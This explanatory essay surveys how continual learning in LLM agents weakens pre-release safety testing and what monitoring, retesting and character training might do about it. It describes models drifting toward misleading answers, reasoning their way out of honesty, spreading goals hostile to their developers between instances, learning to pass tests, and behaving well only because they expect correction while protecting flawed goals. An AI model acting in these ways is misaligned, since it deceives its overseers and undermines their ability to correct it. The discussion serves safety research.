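Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum posts, distinguish between kinds of update. Updates are *bounded* if they can't take a model arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. They are *readable* (the series uses the word "legible") if people can see what the model has learned, for example because it keeps its lessons as text. Both properties are matters of degree, and they affect what an earlier test is worth:

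| | Readable updates | Unreadable updates |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The test still applies roughly, and reviewers can see what changed | The test still applies roughly, but reviewers can't see what changed |
| Unbounded | The test may no longer apply, but reviewers can see when to repeat it | The test may no longer apply, and only new tests can reveal this |

A bound on how much a model can change after testing is useful only if it is tight. Suppose testers found misleading promises in 0.1% of the shop assistant's answers. The developer then guarantees that, for any prompt, the probability of any kind of answer will stay within one percentage point of the tested version's. Later versions could still make misleading promises in up to 1.1% of their answers, eleven times the rate the testers found.

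Developers also have to measure how far the model has moved from the tested version. If each update can change how often the model gives a certain kind of answer by one percentage point, a hundred updates could take that answer from never to always. The training objective in *Beyond Static Models* (2026) penalizes moving away from earlier aligned versions, which discourages drift but doesn't cap it. The Oxford article instead suggests setting a measurable limit and retesting a model when it crosses that limit. Developers can measure the distance only on the prompts they try.

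If an assistant has stored a harmful lesson as text, its developer can delete the entry, but nobody knows how to remove a lesson reliably from a model's weights. Developers can also test text lessons one at a time. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) froze an agent's notes after 30 of 40 database tasks, then compared its performance on the last ten with all its notes and with one entry removed, repeating each comparison five times. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) points out that retraining a whole model changes every weight, so an unwanted change can spread to all its tasks at once.

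People who can read an entry may still be unable to predict its effects, especially when several harmless entries combine. Subramani and colleagues also warn that agents limited to text might lose out to more capable competitors. Their post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites an argument by the researcher Steven Byrnes that a model can't build whole new fields of knowledge through its context window alone. Text is also easier to copy than weights, so an agent could more easily spread what it had learned to other agents.

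A model may be able to combine in-context learning with weight updates. Chan's *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* tests whether information in the context helps a model recognize its current task, which could make weight updates more precise.

Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly offer agents with unbounded, unreadable updates. But companies might use such agents internally and release tested snapshots of them. Tests of the snapshots would then give little evidence about the agents that keep learning inside the company.

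### Three ways goals might change in use

The series describes three ways a model's goals might change during deployment. The best supported is training on tasks that nobody chose with alignment in mind. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour, but a deployed model may learn from whatever work its users give it, much as people paid by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time. One experiment trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

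Experiments on emergent misalignment and on training for users' approval show that this kind of change can happen. It can also be hard to foresee. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often. But many of the experiments deliberately rewarded harmful behaviour, so they don't show how often ordinary work would change a model's goals.

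A model might also change its goals by reflecting on them. The researcher Richard Ngo uses the term *value systematization* for the process of coming to see one's earlier values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. For example, a person might start with ordinary moral intuitions and end up caring mainly about total welfare. The shop's email assistant might similarly decide that honesty matters only because it keeps customers satisfied. It would then have no reason to be honest when a lie would please them more.

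Such conclusions used to disappear when a conversation ended, but an agent with lasting memory could keep them. Subramani and colleagues expect reflection to begin when goals conflict, when a new situation leaves human preferences unclear, or when developers encourage it. They acknowledge that several other researchers disagree with them about what triggers value systematization, and they recommend experiments to test this. This route is still conjecture. Reflection might also improve a model's values, for example by extending its concern to animals.

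Goals might also spread from one running copy of a model, or *instance*, to others. There is some evidence of indirect spread. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X, and treats this as a character trait that spread through the internet. The forum series describes chatbot personas that persuaded users to share prompts that would recreate the personas elsewhere. Direct spread through shared memories or weight updates is still conjecture.

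A test before release could easily miss a rare bad goal that later spreads to other instances of the model. If the goal appears in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has a 99% chance of missing it. At a million conversations a day, it would appear about once a day. Its direct influence on the model would usually end with that conversation, but shared memory or updates could carry it to other instances.

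Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developers. The model wouldn't have to hide anything during testing, because the goal might not have appeared yet. Redwood still thought this quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were poor at long-term planning and stealth. Of the five companies whose safety documents Redwood examined, only Anthropic discussed the risk. It did so in its report on Claude Mythos, but didn't mention the risk in that report's overall assessment.

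The three routes could reinforce one another. An agent might learn a bad habit from its work, turn it into a broader goal by reflecting on it, and pass that goal on to other instances. Nobody has reported the whole sequence.

### Repeating the tests

Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest general-purpose systems after every update when they learn often and separately for each user. Even one shared model on Cursor's five-hour cycle could have about 1,750 versions in a year. Longer tests would also delay each update. Jackson and colleagues keep the cycle short partly so that each version trains on its own answers. Training on an older version's answers would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

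Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss slow drift. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful and each update adds 0.05 percentage points. A test on 1,000 prompts has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so no single update looks suspicious. After 100 updates the rate is 7%, and a comparison with the original version would clearly show the increase. The taxonomy paper recommends comparing new versions with a frozen baseline in this way and keeping a saved copy of the old model to restore if necessary.

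Agents with long memories are harder to test realistically. Developers could write artificial memories, but these may lack the chains of cause and effect that build up over months of real use. A system that learns while being tested might also learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose switching off learning during each test to prevent this.

They also propose testing systems over whole learning histories before release. Developers would regularly test many copies of a system as they learn from different users and tasks in a simulated environment. They could then train a monitor to predict how a deployed copy's behaviour will change, given its current state and upcoming experiences. The proposal cites an earlier model that predicted how a language model's behaviour changes within a conversation, but forecasting changes over months of learning remains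 a proposal.

Such forecasts might fail if the learning process is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. If a difference doubles every ten updates, one part in a million becomes large within 200 updates. A system might also be able to settle into several patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the simulations. Testers would need only one bad history to show that such a pattern exists, but they couldn't rule it out with any finite number of good ones.

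Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want developers to design systems whose learning is easier to predict. One option is an update rule that makes systems with different histories more alike, as retraining did for the bank's predictions when borrowers responded weakly. Developers could also stop a system from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or undo recent learning when the system's behaviour becomes unpredictable.

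The Oxford article suggests checking a model's internal mechanisms as well as its behaviour. For example, if researchers had identified 50 internal features responsible for refusing harmful requests, they could check after each update whether those features still worked. This might be quicker than trying thousands of prompts and could reveal damage earlier, but mature tools for tracking such features through training don't exist yet.

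Laws can go out of date in a similar way. Some provisions of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Wilf-Townsend notes that if a smaller model gained dangerous abilities through use, these thresholds would become a less reliable guide to which models need regulation.

### Small doses of character training

Frequent updates could also help with alignment, but Subramani and colleagues caution that methods that are good at teaching skills during deployment may not be as good at teaching alignment.

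They suggest adding a little *character training*, which teaches a model lasting values and habits, before each daily redeployment. They compare this with Cursor's update cycle, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention any character training. Cursor's experience therefore shows that frequent redeployment is practical, but not that adding character training works.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Researchers trained several models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Attempts to get past the models' safety training then succeeded between 20% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, up from about 2%. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety examples, one for every 20 chemistry examples, the rate stayed at about 2%. The added examples also prevented most of the decline in scores on tests of the models' values.

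This safeguard was effective and needed little safety data, but ordinary chemistry lessons don't reward harmful behaviour. In the therapy experiments of Williams and colleagues, where simulated users did reward it, safety data made little difference. Small amounts of safety data may therefore prevent forgetting without overcoming feedback that keeps rewarding harmful behaviour.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of character-trained models that earn rewards for breaking their rules, calls it unclear whether the effects of character training survive further reinforcement learning. It cites a case in which a small share of conflicting examples erased the effects of earlier alignment training.

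*Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as an old task that fine-tuning should preserve, so the model should do about as well on safety examples after an update as before. A developer can measure this directly, but only for the situations the examples cover.

### When a system expects correction

Good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals if a system understands that its developers will correct it for misbehaving. A system with bad goals may then also have a reason to behave well, because misbehaviour could lead its developers to change those goals. A system's good behaviour while it expects correction therefore reveals less about what it would do otherwise. More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem, because the system may expect correction in all of them.

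A system with roughly good goals also has a reason to preserve them, so it might help its developers by reporting feedback that rewards the wrong behaviour or warning them that an update has affected its judgement. Subramani and colleagues think that if training has instilled good motivations deeply enough, later reflection may never dramatically override them. They also expect that an honest agent with a detailed memory of its actions could explain its decisions better. This is a plausible argument for getting the goals roughly right before deployment, but nobody has shown that it holds over long periods of learning. The system might also protect the remaining flaws in its goals. Its developers would also need evidence beyond good behaviour to know whether those goals were roughly good to begin with.
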